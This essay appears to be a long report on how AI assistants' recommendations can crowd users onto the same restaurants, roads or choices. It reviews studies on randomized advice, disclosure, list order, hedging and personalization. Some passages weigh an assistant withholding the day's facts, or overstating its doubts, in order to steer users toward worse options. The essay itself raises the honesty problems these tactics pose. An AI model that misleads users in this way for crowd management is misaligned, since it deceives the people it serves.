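In *Do you trust recommendations?* (2018), a Toulouse School of Economics interview, Hörner acknowledged that some users will get terrible recommendations for the benefit of others, and said that firms should try to subsidize those users. He also warned that people who realize they are guinea pigs may start to question every recommendation. A driver who knows the area may recognize that a suggested road is slow, ignore the advice and trust the app less next time.

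None of these examples includes crowding, since the bistro is equally good however many people eat there. Hörner named the traffic that Waze itself causes as a subject for future work. *Bayesian Incentive-Compatible Bandit Exploration* (2015), which credits Kremer and colleagues with starting this field, mentions an extension in which several people choose at once and can affect one another's results.

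### Randomized advice for scientists

Choosing a research method is harder than choosing a restaurant because it involves many decisions that affect one another. *Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science* (Fazelpour, O'Brien and Rubin, 2026) simulated a community of 100 research teams, each looking for the best combination of 20 yes-or-no decisions. The value of each decision depended on nine others. In each round, a team could copy a more successful neighbor, change one decision within its own expertise or ask an AI system, which advised on only ten of the decisions. The researchers ran each setting 1,000 times.

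With uniform advice, the AI gave every team that asked the ten settings of the most successful team in the community. This reduced the variety of approaches by 25% on average compared with communities without AI. Early results improved, but teams often settled too soon on a mediocre combination. With randomized advice, the AI instead gave the settings of a team picked at random from the top tenth.

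Randomizing the advice worked well when the ten decisions the AI advised on were independent of the other ten, and it preserved the benefits of AI advice even when teams asked often. When the two sets of decisions were closely linked, randomizing was useless or harmful, because settings that worked for one successful team didn't suit another team's remaining choices. Fitting the advice to each team helped under a wider range of conditions. Even randomized advice left less variety than no AI at all.

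This is a reason not to treat variety as valuable in itself. But the simulated teams could tell immediately whether a suggestion was an improvement, so bad advice wasted only one round. Real researchers might follow bad advice for years. One team's success also didn't reduce another's, so the simulation doesn't cover crowding or races to publish first.

### Exploring without sacrificing anyone

Some researchers have tried to get the benefits of exploration while staying loyal to each user. *Fiduciary Bandits* (Bahar, Ben-Porat and colleagues, 2019) describes a system that may never recommend an option it knows to be worse, in expectation, than what the user would get alone. (A "bandit" is a problem of choosing between options with unknown rewards, named after the slot machine.) In the restaurant example, the assistant could test the noodle bar if the bistro had scored 4, but not if it had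 scored 7. The researchers found an algorithm that follows this rule and approaches the best achievable result as the number of users grows. *Efficient Individually Rational Recommender System under Stochastic Order* (Bahar, Ben-Porat and colleagues, 2025) gives an approximately optimal method under a similar rule, for cases in which the options' possible rewards can be ranked in a certain way.

The rule protects users only from recommendations worse than what they would have chosen alone. If a diner would have gone to the bistro, the assistant can't recommend somewhere worse, but it can recommend the bistro even if it knows of a better restaurant. The loyalty described earlier is stricter because it requires the assistant to recommend the best option it knows of.

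*Incentivizing Exploration with Selective Data Disclosure* (Immorlica, Mao and colleagues, 2018) describes a system that shows each user the choices and results of some earlier users instead of recommending anything. Small groups at the start see only their own members' results. If one group has a bad first meal at the noodle bar and gives up on it, another may have a good one and keep going, so an unlucky start doesn't turn everyone away. Later users see results from many groups together. The designers fix in advance whose results each person will see, so they can't pick out reviews that favor a particular restaurant. Users get genuine evidence and make their own choice, but the method works only if the system withholds some of the available results from the earliest users.

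## The view that users should be told about crowding and left to choose

On this view, an assistant should tell users what it knows about crowding and let them choose. If someone asks for a restaurant near the station, the assistant might answer that the Italian place is the better of two nearby but usually has a 40-minute wait after seven. The assistant then doesn't have to send anyone to a worse option or decide whose evening matters more.

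Disclosure avoids the main objections to spreading. The assistant doesn't hide a better option from anyone, and it can give everyone the same answer, so users who compare answers will find nothing to resent. Users also keep control over a choice whose consequences they will bear.

People also know things about themselves that an assistant doesn't. Suppose a highway usually takes 45 minutes but takes two hours one day in ten, while a back road always takes an hour. The highway is faster on average, so most commuters will probably prefer it, but someone with a flight to catch may want the back road. An assistant that flips a coin for each user sends about half the people with flights down the highway. If it describes both roads instead, drivers can choose for themselves without telling it their plans.

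If drivers on roads A and B from the earlier example are told about crowding and left to choose, they will at best reach the user equilibrium, where everyone needs 60 minutes, unless some are willing to take a slower road for other people's sake. They may not reach even that, because they all receive the information at once and each driver's best choice depends on what the others do.

### Overreaction and oscillation

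Traffic engineers were studying this problem around 1990, when several countries were testing in-car guidance systems. Kaysi's (1992) MIT doctoral thesis, *Framework and Models for the Provision of Real-Time Driver Information*, uses "overreaction" for cases in which drivers' responses to traffic information move congestion from one road to another. If the congestion then moves back, the result is oscillation. A French radio service that advised people when and how to drive to their holidays had led to overreaction.

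The two identical roads, North and South, show how easily drivers can overcorrect when they are told about crowding. Suppose 70% of drivers took North yesterday and needed 76 minutes, while the rest took South and needed 44. This morning everyone sees both figures. The roads even out if two in seven of the North drivers switch and nobody leaves South. If half of the North drivers switch instead, South gets 65% of the traffic and takes 72 minutes. If they all switch, everyone needs 100 minutes. Whenever more than four in seven switch, the roads become more unequal than they were yesterday, and tomorrow's report will encourage an even bigger move back.

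Overreaction happens because drivers, or the people who inform them, fail to predict how others will respond. Kaysi distinguishes it from concentration, which can occur even if everyone is rational. Drivers with poor information spread out partly because they make different mistakes. Accurate information removes those mistakes, so drivers with similar preferences end up on the same road at the same time.

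Ben-Akiva, de Palma and Kaysi, in *Dynamic network models and driver information systems* (1991), argued that information could do harm as well as good, and that predicting its effects would require models of how drivers acquire and use it. Arnott, de Palma and Lindsey, in *Does providing information to drivers reduce traffic congestion?* (1991), modeled a morning rush hour in which commuters choose when to leave and which of two routes to take, and each route's capacity varies randomly. Telling every driver the exact capacities lowers the expected cost of travel. Imperfect information may not, and it can worsen congestion by changing when people leave home.

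*Potential detrimental effects of real-time route recommendations in traffic networks* (Toso, Frasca and Kibangou, 2023) models another way information can backfire. In the model, some drivers follow an app that compares current travel times on two roads, but those times don't include the queue to get onto either road. The app can therefore keep recommending a short road that is already at capacity, and traffic builds up at the entrance even though the two roads together could carry everyone. This is most likely when many drivers use the app and follow it closely.

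Evidence from real cities is more encouraging. *Mitigating Traffic Congestion* examined 99 urban areas in the United States between 1994 and 2014, as they introduced 511 systems, which provide traffic information to the public. Congestion fell in cities that adopted them, saving an estimated 175 million hours of travel a year. But probably only some drivers checked these services before a trip, and overreaction becomes more likely as the share of informed drivers grows. In a simulation that Kaysi cites, traffic could oscillate when 90% of drivers got shortest-route guidance.

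### What people do with traffic reports

Laboratory experiments can show what happens when everyone is informed. Selten, Chmura and colleagues (2007), in *Commuters route choice behaviour*, had groups of 18 people, mostly students, choose between a main road and a side road 200 times. The main road took 6 + 2n units of time with n drivers on it, and the side road took 12 + 3n. Both took 30 when 12 people chose the main road and six chose the side road. After each round, players in half of the 12 groups learned only their own travel time, while the rest learned the times on both roads.

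The average number on the side road was almost exactly six with either kind of feedback, but the number in each round kept varying by one or two players until the end. Reporting both travel times reduced the variation only slightly. The fluctuations made the average trip only about 3% longer than at equilibrium. The players who changed roads most often tended to earn the least.

The groups stayed close to equilibrium although nobody coordinated them, and one likely reason is that the players reacted differently. About 44% mostly changed roads after a slow trip. Another 14% changed after a fast one, presumably because they expected the fast road to attract a crowd. The remaining 42% showed no strong tendency. If all 18 players had changed roads after every slow trip, the crowd would have moved back and forth between the roads.

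People may also need practice. *Congestion Information and Efficiency*, another laboratory study, found that informing everyone made outcomes worse at first but better in the long run, as people adjusted. This is encouraging for commuting, which people do every day, but less so for choosing a college, which people don't do often enough to learn by repetition.

Helbing, Schönhof and Kern, in *Volatile Decision Dynamics*, tried to improve the information players received. Nine players repeatedly chose between two options, each of which paid less as more players chose it. At equilibrium, six players took the first option, three took the second, and everyone earned 10 points. A report that both options pay 10 gives players no reason to switch, but little reason to stay. In one version, each player therefore also saw what they would have earned by switching, including the effect of their own arrival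 on the other option. At equilibrium, that was 4 points for players on the first option and 6 for players on the second.

Players who saw these figures switched less. Showing players the current payoff of both options raised average earnings above the level reached when they saw only their own payoff, and showing them these figures raised earnings three times as much. Even the lowest earner with these figures earned more than the highest earner who saw only their own payoff.

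This format would need some adjusting for a city, where one more car hardly changes anyone's travel time. An assistant could instead report what would happen if many drivers made the same choice. For example, if drivers were split evenly between North and South and a tenth of all drivers switched from North to South, South would take 68 minutes instead of 60.

In their last two versions, Helbing and colleagues kept changing the payoffs, so the equilibrium moved. In one of the two, each player also got a personal recommendation. The computer calculated how many players needed to switch, then advised that many to switch and the rest to stay. This produced the least overreaction of the five versions. Players followed about 92% of recommendations to stay, but they were less willing to follow recommendations to switch, especially when these had been unreliable. Each refusal made the recommendations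 even less reliable.

That version combined disclosure with spreading, since players could see each option's payoff and also got different recommendations. The recommendations were meant only to produce the user equilibrium, so nobody had to give up points for the group.

If an assistant gives users both a recommendation and information about crowding, they may follow the recommendation and ignore the information. In *The impact of travel information's accuracy on route-choice*, Ben-Elia, Di Pace and colleagues gave 36 people a choice between a road that was fast on average but unpredictable, a slower but reliable one, and a third that was slower still. Participants saw estimated times for all three and a suggested route, and afterwards they saw the actual times. The suggestion influenced their choices more than the estimates did. The roads didn't fill up as people chose them, but the result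 suggests that an assistant could recommend the Italian restaurant, add that it may be full, and still send enough users there to fill it.

### Publishing the rule but not the day's facts

An assistant can also be open about how it makes recommendations without revealing everything it knows on a given day. Game theorists call the result a correlated equilibrium if each user does best by following the recommendation they receive, as long as the others follow theirs. Withholding some information in this way can work better than full disclosure.

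Suppose that one day in five, an accident on road A makes the trip take 150 minutes. Only the assistant knows when there has been an accident. It announces that on accident days it will send everyone to B, and on other days it will send a random quarter of drivers to A and the rest to B. Over 20 days, a driver can expect to be sent to A four times and to B 16 times. Four of those 16 days are accident days, but the driver can't tell which. If the driver ignored the advice and took A on all 16, 12 trips would take 40 minutes and four would take 150, an average of 67.5. Road B always takes 60 minutes, so following the advice is better.

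With this policy, the average trip takes 55 minutes on ordinary days and 60 on accident days, or 56 overall. If the assistant announced every accident, drivers would reach the user equilibrium on ordinary days and all take B on the others, so trips would take 60 minutes every day. This is consistent with the earlier result that drivers who can see the numbers won't go beyond the user equilibrium, because these drivers can't see them. If they could look up accidents elsewhere, the policy would stop working. The policy also raises a separate question about honesty, because on most ordinary days the assistant knowingly sends a driver down a road that is 20 minutes slower, though the driver knows in advance that this will happen.

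Zhu and Savla (2022), in *An Experimental Study on Learning Correlated Equilibrium in Routing Games*, tested recommendations of this kind on 33 students. Each student sat alone at a computer that simulated the other drivers and chose among three routes 100 times. The students saw forecasts for five possible traffic conditions, a recommended route and a rating of the recommendations based on earlier participants' reviews. By the end, the rating was close to its maximum and the students nearly always took the recommended route.

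This is only weak evidence that people would follow such advice in real traffic. The researchers told participants to follow it more often when the rating was higher, and paid them up to $10 extra for making choices similar to those of earlier participants.

### A warning that defeated itself

The most direct test of telling users about the crowd is the experiment by Ezaki and colleagues with the two identical roads. They ran groups of 50 AI agents for 60 rounds, using the small model GPT-5.4 mini without its reasoning mode. Each agent could see its own last five trips and, in all but one condition, a message sent to the whole group. If the agents split evenly between the roads, each trip would take 60 minutes.

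| Message to all 50 agents | Average trip | Share taking the previously less crowded road |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96 minutes | 96% |
| Yesterday's times on both roads | 71 minutes | 69% |
| A tip naming the less crowded road | 64 minutes | 54% |
| The tip plus a warning | 95 minutes | 4% |

Without any message, the agents oscillated between the two roads. Each morning nearly all of them left the slow road, which made the other one slow. The simple tip worked best because about half the agents followed it.

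The warning, one extra sentence, was that many drivers would probably see the same information and switch to the recommended road, which might then become congested. Almost all the agents therefore avoided that road. In a typical round, 47 agents spent 95 minutes on one road, although any one of them could have switched and arrived in 26. The next day, they received the same recommendation with the same warning. Ezaki and colleagues ran all ten groups to round 100, and the pattern continued in every group.

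The result is a problem for the claim that disclosure deceives nobody. The warning predicted that many drivers would switch, and it was wrong day after day because the agents believed it. Since a forecast may change what happens, an assistant has to predict what users will do after reading it, as Kaysi had already proposed for guidance systems. With two identical roads, the only forecast that stays true is that both will be equally busy. That doesn't help a user choose between them, and copies of one model might all respond by picking the same road.

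More information helped only in some cases. Adding yesterday's travel times to the warning cut the average trip from 95 to 86 minutes, but adding them to the simple tip raised the average from 64 to 80, because too many agents followed the tip. Rewording the warning also changed the average, which was 83 minutes with one paraphrase and almost 100 with a more forceful version.

When the researchers replaced the warning with travel times halfway through a run, at least 96% of the agents took the empty road in the next round and jammed it. The swings then shrank, and average trips soon settled at around 70 minutes.

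The warning had a smaller effect on other models. It added about 3 minutes for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 5 for Gemini 3.5 Flash, and neither model's agents converged on one road as completely. But both models were already doing badly with the simple tip, which only about a quarter of their agents followed.

Reasoning didn't reliably fix the problem. When GPT-5.4 mini reasoned before answering, the warning added 3 minutes at low effort and 12 at medium effort, compared with 28 without reasoning. GPT-6 Luna, a newer model, did worse when it reasoned. At its default setting, it jammed one road even with the simple tip, and the average trip took 92 minutes. Its agents usually explained their choices by what other drivers would do, so they had apparently considered crowding without being warned.

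### Warning only some of the agents

Ezaki and colleagues also gave the tip and warning to some agents while the others saw only yesterday's travel times. In groups of 20, the average trip took 71 minutes with nobody warned, 65 with five warned, 69 with ten, 80 with 15 and 95 with everyone warned. Groups of 50 had their shortest average trip, 63.5 minutes, with 12 warned. In both group sizes, trips were shorter when about a quarter of the agents were warned than when all or none were.

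The reason is that the two messages cause opposite errors. About 70% of the agents who see travel times take the previously faster road, which is too many, and only 4% of the warned agents do, which is far too few. If 30% of agents get the warning and each group keeps responding in the same way, the share on that road is

0.7 × 70% + 0.3 × 4% ≈ 50%.

The actual results were a few minutes worse than an even split, partly because the agents' choices still varied from day to day.

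Disclosure itself may therefore work better when an assistant varies it, which is a form of spreading that gives users different information instead of different recommendations. This gives up one attraction of disclosure, that users in the same circumstances get the same answer.

Varying the message also requires the developer to know how users will respond to each version. Claude Haiku's agents followed the simple tip 26% of the time and the tip with the warning 13% of the time. If those rates held, no mixture of the two messages would divide the agents evenly. In the main experiment, giving all 50 GPT agents the simple tip worked about as well as the best mixture. Before varying what it tells people, a developer should check whether giving everyone the same new message would be enough.

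### Why people did better

Ezaki and colleagues then recruited 240 people to play the same game in 12 groups of 20, with a bonus for shorter trips. Six groups saw the previous day's travel times, and six saw the tip with the warning. The average trip took about 62 minutes in both cases, the same as if all 20 players had chosen by coin flip. No group of people got the tip without the warning, so the experiment doesn't isolate the warning's effect on people. But they clearly didn't make the same mistake as the agents.

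Under both messages, people took the previously less crowded road 51% of the time on average. But some people usually took the road the message pointed to and others usually avoided it, and these habits tended to persist from the first half of the game to the second. Of the people who saw the warning, 38 said they normally took the faster-looking road, and 47 said they normally took the other one because they expected people to switch. The agents lacked this variety, and in matching groups of 20, 98 out of 100 warned agents followed the tip less than 10% of the time.

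Differing habits protect a group from crowding because its members' errors cancel out. Ten people who always follow a tip and ten who always avoid it will divide evenly every day, which 20 coin flips rarely do. Ezaki and colleagues consider this a plausible explanation for the even split but didn't test it separately. It can't be the full explanation, because an even mix of followers and avoiders is useful only when the roads should be equally full. Players in an experiment by Selten and colleagues needed a split of 12 to six and reached it, so learning from experience probably matters too.

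People also learned to take advantage of the agents. Another 24 groups of 20 players each included 5, 10 or 15 GPT agents, and everyone saw the tip and the warning.

| Agents among 20 players | Average trip, people | Average trip, agents | Average trip, everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 61 minutes | 61 minutes | 61 minutes |
| 10 | 57 minutes | 67 minutes | 62 minutes |
| 15 | 44 minutes | 80 minutes | 71 minutes |

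With 15 agents, the five people chose, 91% of the time, the road the agents were avoiding. They couldn't fix the imbalance, because even if all five took that road, the 15 agents on the other would still need 80 minutes. People could find the emptier road without understanding the agents, by leaving a road after a slow trip and staying after a fast one. On average, participants guessed that between 63% and 69% of the players were AI, whether the true figure was 25%, 50% or 75%.

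People who read that a restaurant may be crowded draw on their own habits and experience to decide what to do. That input is lost when they tell an AI agent to read the notice and book a table for them. If thousands of people use the same agent, they may all end up in the same queue while people who book for themselves get a table.

The experiment is still very different from that situation. It had only two identical roads, and players learned their travel time immediately. The agents, unlike the people, were also told to consider how other drivers might react, which probably encouraged them to outguess the crowd. No group mixed several AI models. Claude Haiku and Gemini Flash were also too reluctant to follow the tip, so mixing them with GPT-5.4 mini might not have balanced the roads.

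## Offering several options, or a hedged answer, instead of one recommendation

An assistant can also avoid sending everyone to the same place by naming a few good options, describing the advantages of each and letting the user decide. People with different tastes will then choose differently, so they spread out without the assistant steering anyone to an option they like less.

Suppose an Italian and a Thai restaurant near a station each seat 100 people, and 200 people ask an assistant where to have dinner there. Of these, 120 prefer Italian food and 80 prefer Thai. If the assistant recommends the Italian place to everyone, 100 people find it full. If it flips a coin for each user, the two restaurants fill about evenly, but about half the diners go to the one they like less. If it describes both and people choose the food they prefer, only 20 find the Italian place full, and the Thai place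 has room for them.

The menu does this well because the number of diners who prefer each restaurant roughly matches its number of seats. If 95% of the diners wanted pasta, 90 people would find the Italian place full. Still, people seem to vary more in their choices than an assistant choosing for them. In *The Basic B*** Effect*, 348 people each picked at least ten items from lists of 150 films, books or podcasts. An AI agent that knew nothing about them chose from the same lists and picked much more popular items. If an assistant names only three restaurants, differences in taste do less to spread diners out.

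### The order of the list

An assistant that doesn't want to give a single firm answer has four main alternatives. It can list options without ranking them, rank them with its favorite first, or shuffle them into a random order for each user. It can also state its uncertainty, with or without a list. For example, it might suggest an Italian restaurant but add that it isn't sure of the opening hours.

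Even an unranked list has to start with something. If it starts with the same option for everyone, and most people take the first item, it works much like a single recommendation. Suppose an assistant lists the two identical roads, North and South, in that order, and 80% of drivers take North. North then needs 84 minutes and South 36, and the average trip takes

60 + 160(0.8 − 0.5)² = 74.4 minutes.

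If the assistant shuffles the order for each driver, the average returns to about 60 minutes, even if everyone takes the first road listed. In that case, shuffling divides the drivers exactly as randomized advice would, but each driver also sees the other road and can take it.

### How many people take the first item?

Position bias is the tendency to choose an option because of its place in a list. Feenberg, Ganguli and colleagues measured it in *It's Good to Be First*, using a weekly email that lists new economics papers for more than 23,000 subscribers. The order was effectively random, yet the paper listed first got 33% more views, 29% more downloads and 27% more citations. This advantage is sizable but much smaller than in the example. If the first of two identical roads got a third more drivers than the second, the average trip would take only 60.8 minutes.

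The travel site Expedia showed hotels in random order in about 30% of the searches in a dataset from 2012 and 2013. *Trade-Offs Between Ranking Objectives* (Greminger, 2022) estimates that moving a hotel from the middle of the list to the top raised its chance of a click by about 40% and of a booking by 38%. *The Power of Rankings*, which also uses an experiment at Expedia, found that a hotel's position affected whether people looked at it, but not whether they booked it once they had looked.

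Position bias may therefore arise mainly because people don't read to the end, in which case it should be weaker in a list of two or three options. In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025), order shifted people's choices between products by only 4 percentage points, which could have been chance. Even in the experiment with 150 items, people's choices were almost equally varied whether the order was random or chosen by an AI, though having to pick at least ten items probably made people browse. None of these experiments tested lists in a chatbot's answer, where a user who assumes that the assistant puts its best suggestion first has a good reason to choose that one.

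AI agents that read the list for a user can be much more sensitive to order. In the same 2025 experiments, the small model GPT-4.1 Nano favored the first product by 90 percentage points, while Claude 3.5 Haiku disfavored it by 35. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) reports that AI shoppers took the first option in 56% of nearly 15,000 trials. When the products cost the same and nothing else distinguished them, every model almost always took the first. Choosing between identical roads is the same kind of choice, so a fixed list with North first could send nearly all agents that way.

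Agents aren't always more biased than people. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) reports that people favored the early positions far more than most models did in an experiment with 48 songs in random order. People seem more likely to lose patience with a long list, while agents seem to have more trouble choosing between tied options.

### What shuffling costs

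Some organizations already shuffle their lists. The email that Feenberg and colleagues studied has listed papers in a new random order for each recipient since September 2015. Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer network, listed answers with equal scores by date until August 2009, when it began shuffling them. According to *Quantifying the Impact of Cognitive Biases in Question-Answering Systems* (2019), an older answer was up to 30% more likely to be chosen when it came first than when the order was random.

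Stack Exchange shuffled only tied answers, where shuffling does the least harm. When some options are better than others, a random order hides which ones. Greminger estimates that travelers would do better with a list that puts the most appealing hotels first than with a random one. *Measurement and applications of position bias in a marketplace search engine* (2022) warns that fully random results would lead to fewer successful matches between customers and professionals, and that customers who notice a senseless order may stop trusting the site's rankings.

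Shuffling the options also conflicts with ordinary design advice. *Human-AI Interaction Design Standards* (2025) recommends listing the most likely option first so that people can finish quickly. An assistant can largely satisfy both aims by ranking options that differ in quality and shuffling those that are about equally good.

A developer could go further and use the order to correct an imbalance in users' preferences. Suppose half of all drivers take whichever road comes first, and 70% of the others prefer North. If the assistant lists North first for 30% of users, the share on North is

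0.5 × 30% + 0.5 × 70% = 50%.

Choosing the order of the list this way works only if enough people follow it. If just a fifth of drivers take the first item, North still gets 56% of the traffic even when the assistant lists South first for everyone. It is also a form of spreading, because the assistant uses the list to steer people whether or not they notice.

The order of the options has even less influence when they differ clearly and the assistant describes them accurately. If a list gave the travel times at the system optimum, 40 minutes for road A and 60 minutes for road B, hardly anyone would take B, even if it were listed first. Listing options accurately therefore has the same limit as telling users about crowding.

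### Getting more than the obvious options

Offering several options is of little use if every user's list leaves out the same good one. Asking for something less obvious isn't enough, since the models Collier tested then converged on the same second answer. Verbalized sampling makes a model consider several answers together. As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes it, the developer asks for, say, five jokes about coffee with a probability for each, and ordinary software then draws one using those probabilities. An assistant that offers several options can skip the draw and show the whole list.

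Asking for many answers at once may work as well as verbalized sampling. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) measured what share of the possible answers to simple questions a model listed. With a plain request, GPT-4o listed 6% when asked for one answer, 48% when asked for up to ten and 93% when asked for up to 100. With verbalized sampling, the share was 47% for ten answers and 87% for 100.

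Longer lists can also include worse options. Adding seven bad restaurants to a list of three doesn't improve it. *Sampling More, Getting Less* (2026) points out that a measure of variety is misleading when many of the answers are poor. *DIVERGE* (2026), which proposes a method for assistants that search the web before answering, found that just adding a request for variety gave unsatisfactory results.

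Each extra option also takes time to read and compare. A driver approaching a junction needs one instruction, and someone who asks which of five restaurants to book may be tired of comparing them. Explaining how the options differ can reduce this effort. In a user survey for *Entropy Guided Diversification and Preference Elicitation in Agentic Recommendation Systems* (2026), people said that a varied set of cars was easier to compare when the system pointed out trade-offs such as fuel type, and that its follow-up questions reminded them of requirements they had left out, such as their budget.

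### Balanced answers can bring people together

Describing the advantages of each option doesn't necessarily keep people's choices varied. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,510 people ten decision tasks each, from a set of 30, such as choosing how much to invest or how much money to give a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning. In some tasks they talked to a chatbot for about three minutes before deciding, and in others they decided without it.

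Of the considerations the chatbot raised, 62% supported the user's initial leaning. Even so, it narrowed the gap between people who leaned in opposite directions by 0.22 standard deviations, about a fifth of the gap without a chat. The gap narrowed more where the chatbot offered a larger share of opposing arguments, and barely narrowed when the researchers told it to be more supportive. Most of the 249 experts they surveyed had expected the ordinary chatbot to widen the gap.

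A balanced answer can therefore make people's decisions more alike, but whether this causes crowding depends on who changes their mind. Suppose diners are choosing between two restaurants, and half of them lean toward the Italian one. If 90% of that half and 10% of the other half would go there, each restaurant gets half the diners. If balanced advice changes these figures to 70% and 30%, the gap between the groups falls from 80 percentage points to 40, and each restaurant still gets half the diners. If it changes them to 90% and 50%, the gap falls by the same amount, but 70% of diners now go to the Italian restaurant.

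Conlon and Schwardmann measured the gap between the groups, which can't distinguish these cases. Both groups moved by about a tenth of a standard deviation on average across all tasks, but in any particular task one group could have moved much more than the other. The researchers think that people converged largely because they learned something, and answers to questions with a correct solution did become more accurate. Such learning would be a problem in the case of a popular restaurant, because if one place really is better when neither is crowded, people who learn this from a balanced answer will tend to choose it.

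### How people react to uncertain answers

A hedge can reduce crowding if it makes people less likely to follow a recommendation. In the earlier example, where 40% of drivers follow a recommendation to take North, a hedge that halved that share would cut the average trip from 66.4 minutes to 61.6. This holds only if the drivers who ignore the advice still divide evenly between the routes. If they ask another assistant and it also suggests North, the hedge doesn't reduce crowding.

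Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, showed people hard geography questions with the beginning of an AI's answer, such as "I think it's". Participants could rely on the AI or look up the answer themselves. They relied on the AI less when it hedged, and most when it gave a plain answer that didn't mention confidence.

Other ways of showing uncertainty have had less effect. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) gave 192 people AI answers, half of them wrong, to eight difficult medical questions. People agreed with the AI 67% of the time when they saw no uncertainty information, and 66% when they saw an uncertainty score for the whole answer. Highlighting the individual words the model was unsure of raised agreement to 73%. None of the displays made people's final answers more accurate.

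Hedges help most when they appear on wrong answers. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) showed 210 people recordings of someone telling an AI which puzzle piece to place. When participants saw only the AI's usual message, they accepted 78% of its wrong placements. When the researchers added a precise description of each piece, and a hedge whenever the placement was wrong, participants accepted 36% of wrong placements and still accepted 74% of correct ones. But the researchers knew which placements were wrong. When they used the model's own estimate of its uncertainty to decide where to hedge, people became more cautious but didn't make better decisions.

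### Honest and overstated uncertainty

An assistant can use uncertainty as an excuse not to choose. If it has good reason to think one of five restaurants is best for a user, listing all five without saying so withholds the judgment the user asked for. Models don't necessarily hedge too much by default. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites research in which they favored sounding decisive over expressing uncertainty, and used hedging words inconsistently. But a developer worried about too many users crowding into the same choice might be tempted to make them hedge more.

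Whether a hedged answer is honest depends on what the assistant knows. If North and South are identical and it can't tell how other drivers will divide, it can honestly say that either road could be faster. If it knows that road A will take 40 minutes and road B 60, the same statement is false. A useful check is whether the assistant would express the same doubt if it had the same information about the roads but only one user. Crowding can make travel times uncertain, but a wish to spread drivers out isn't evidence about either road.

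Honest uncertainty is therefore most useful for spreading people between options that look about equally good, because people lose little by choosing one over another. To get people to take a worse option, the assistant would have to overstate its doubts. Whether or not this counts as deception, it would make hedges less informative, because they would appear on reliable answers as well as doubtful ones. Users might then learn to ignore them. Rathi and colleagues found that the same bilingual speakers were more likely to disregard expressions of uncertainty in Japanese, where they are more common, than in English. People who got used to hedges about restaurants might also ignore one about the dose of a medicine.

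## Why personalized advice may still send everyone the same way

An assistant that knows its users well may seem to have no need to vary its advice deliberately. People differ in what they like, where they live and how much a delay would matter to them, so advice that fits each person should already vary, and nobody would have to take a worse option to benefit others.

Personalization sometimes works, as it did for the 200 diners whose tastes roughly matched the number of seats at the Italian and Thai restaurants. But it varies advice only because users differ, and they may not differ in the right proportions. Decorrelation varies advice even among users who are alike.

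### Nine drivers in ten want coffee

Suppose North and South are still the same length and width, but North passes a drive-through coffee shop, and 90% of drivers would like coffee on the way. An assistant that considers only each driver's tastes sends that 90% to North. Their trips take 92 minutes, trips on South take 28, and the average is 85.6 minutes, as with any 90:10 split between the two roads.

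Learning more about the drivers helps vary the advice only if the new details differ between drivers and affect which road suits them. The assistant could know everyone's age, job and favorite music and still send nine in ten of them down the road past the coffee shop.

This is poor personalization in one respect, because hardly anyone wants coffee enough to lose an hour for it. Suppose passing the shop is worth eight minutes to each driver who wants coffee. An assistant that considers both coffee and traffic should send drivers to North until it is eight minutes slower than South. That happens when 55% of drivers take North, which takes 64 minutes, and 45% take South, which takes 56. The average trip falls to 60.4 minutes.

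To get there, the assistant has to send 35% of all drivers to South even though they want coffee. These drivers have the same tastes and asked the same question as the coffee drinkers on North, but they get a different answer. Good personalization therefore requires spreading in this case.

Knowing the drivers' tastes still helps the assistant decide whom to send where. If it flipped a coin for every driver, the average trip would take about 60 minutes, but 45% of drivers would miss coffee they wanted, and 5% would pass a coffee shop they didn't want.

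### Shared traits and a shared rule

Two users can get the same recommendation because they are alike or because the same assistant is advising both of them. The law of total covariance separates these two sources of agreement. Consider two drivers over many mornings. Let R₁ be 1 when the assistant sends the first driver to North and 0 when it sends that driver to South, and define R₂ in the same way for the second driver. The covariance of R₁ and R₂ is positive if the drivers tend to get the same road on the same mornings. Let T stand for both drivers' traits on a given morning, such as whether each wants coffee. Then

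Cov(R₁, R₂) = E[Cov(R₁, R₂ | T)] + Cov(E[R₁ | T], E[R₂ | T]),

where E means an average and "| T" means "for given traits."

The first term is the agreement that remains with the drivers' traits held fixed, and it comes from the rule they share. Suppose the assistant ignores coffee and flips one coin each morning for the whole city. Each driver gets North half the time, but always on the same mornings as everyone else. The covariance is ¼, all from the first term. Flipping a separate coin for each driver would reduce it to zero.

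The second term is the agreement that arises when drivers share traits and the rule responds to those traits. Suppose half of all mornings are cold, and 90% of drivers want coffee on cold mornings but only 10% on warm ones. The assistant sends everyone who wants coffee, and no one else, to North. The traits determine every recommendation, so the first term is zero. The share of drivers sent to North is always 40 percentage points above or below its average of one half, so the second term is 0.4², or 0.16.

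These figures translate directly into travel time. With many drivers, the average trip over all mornings takes

60 + 160(m − ½)² + 160C minutes,

where m is the average share of drivers on North and C is the covariance between two typical drivers' recommendations. The single coin gives 100 minutes, and the assistant that responds to the weather gives 85.6. Separate coins would give 60, so in this example personalization causes the crowding.

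Covariance measures only agreement that changes from one morning to the next. If 90% of drivers want coffee every day, C is close to zero, but m is 0.9 and the average trip again takes 85.6 minutes. A developer who checked only whether users' recommendations vary together would miss a road that is jammed every day.

### What AI agents choose for people

*The Basic B*** Effect* examines how much personal information reduces agreement in practice. The first experiment used data on 1,000 American Facebook users from 2007 to 2012. For each user, the researchers drew 50 pairs of pages that the person followed, and GPT-4o picked one page from each pair. A generic version of the agent received no information about the user, while a personalized version received the user's age and gender, ten other pages they followed and a 20-line profile based on their status updates. For comparison, the researchers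 also picked one page from each pair at random.

A choice counted as more distinctive when fewer people followed the page. The generic agent lowered distinctiveness by 0.21 standard deviations and the personalized agent by 0.08. But the personalized agent narrowed each person's range of topics more, by 0.31 standard deviations compared with 0.21 for the generic agent. Both effects on distinctiveness are small, perhaps partly because the agents could choose only among pages the person already liked.

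The second experiment, with films, books and podcasts, had a different result. The personalized agent read a summary of each participant's past ChatGPT conversations and then chose from the same lists as the participant. The generic agent's choices were 2.2 standard deviations less distinctive than people's own, but the personalized agent's were 0.74 standard deviations more distinctive. It spread its choices across categories about as evenly as people did, but the items it picked for each person were slightly more similar to one another.

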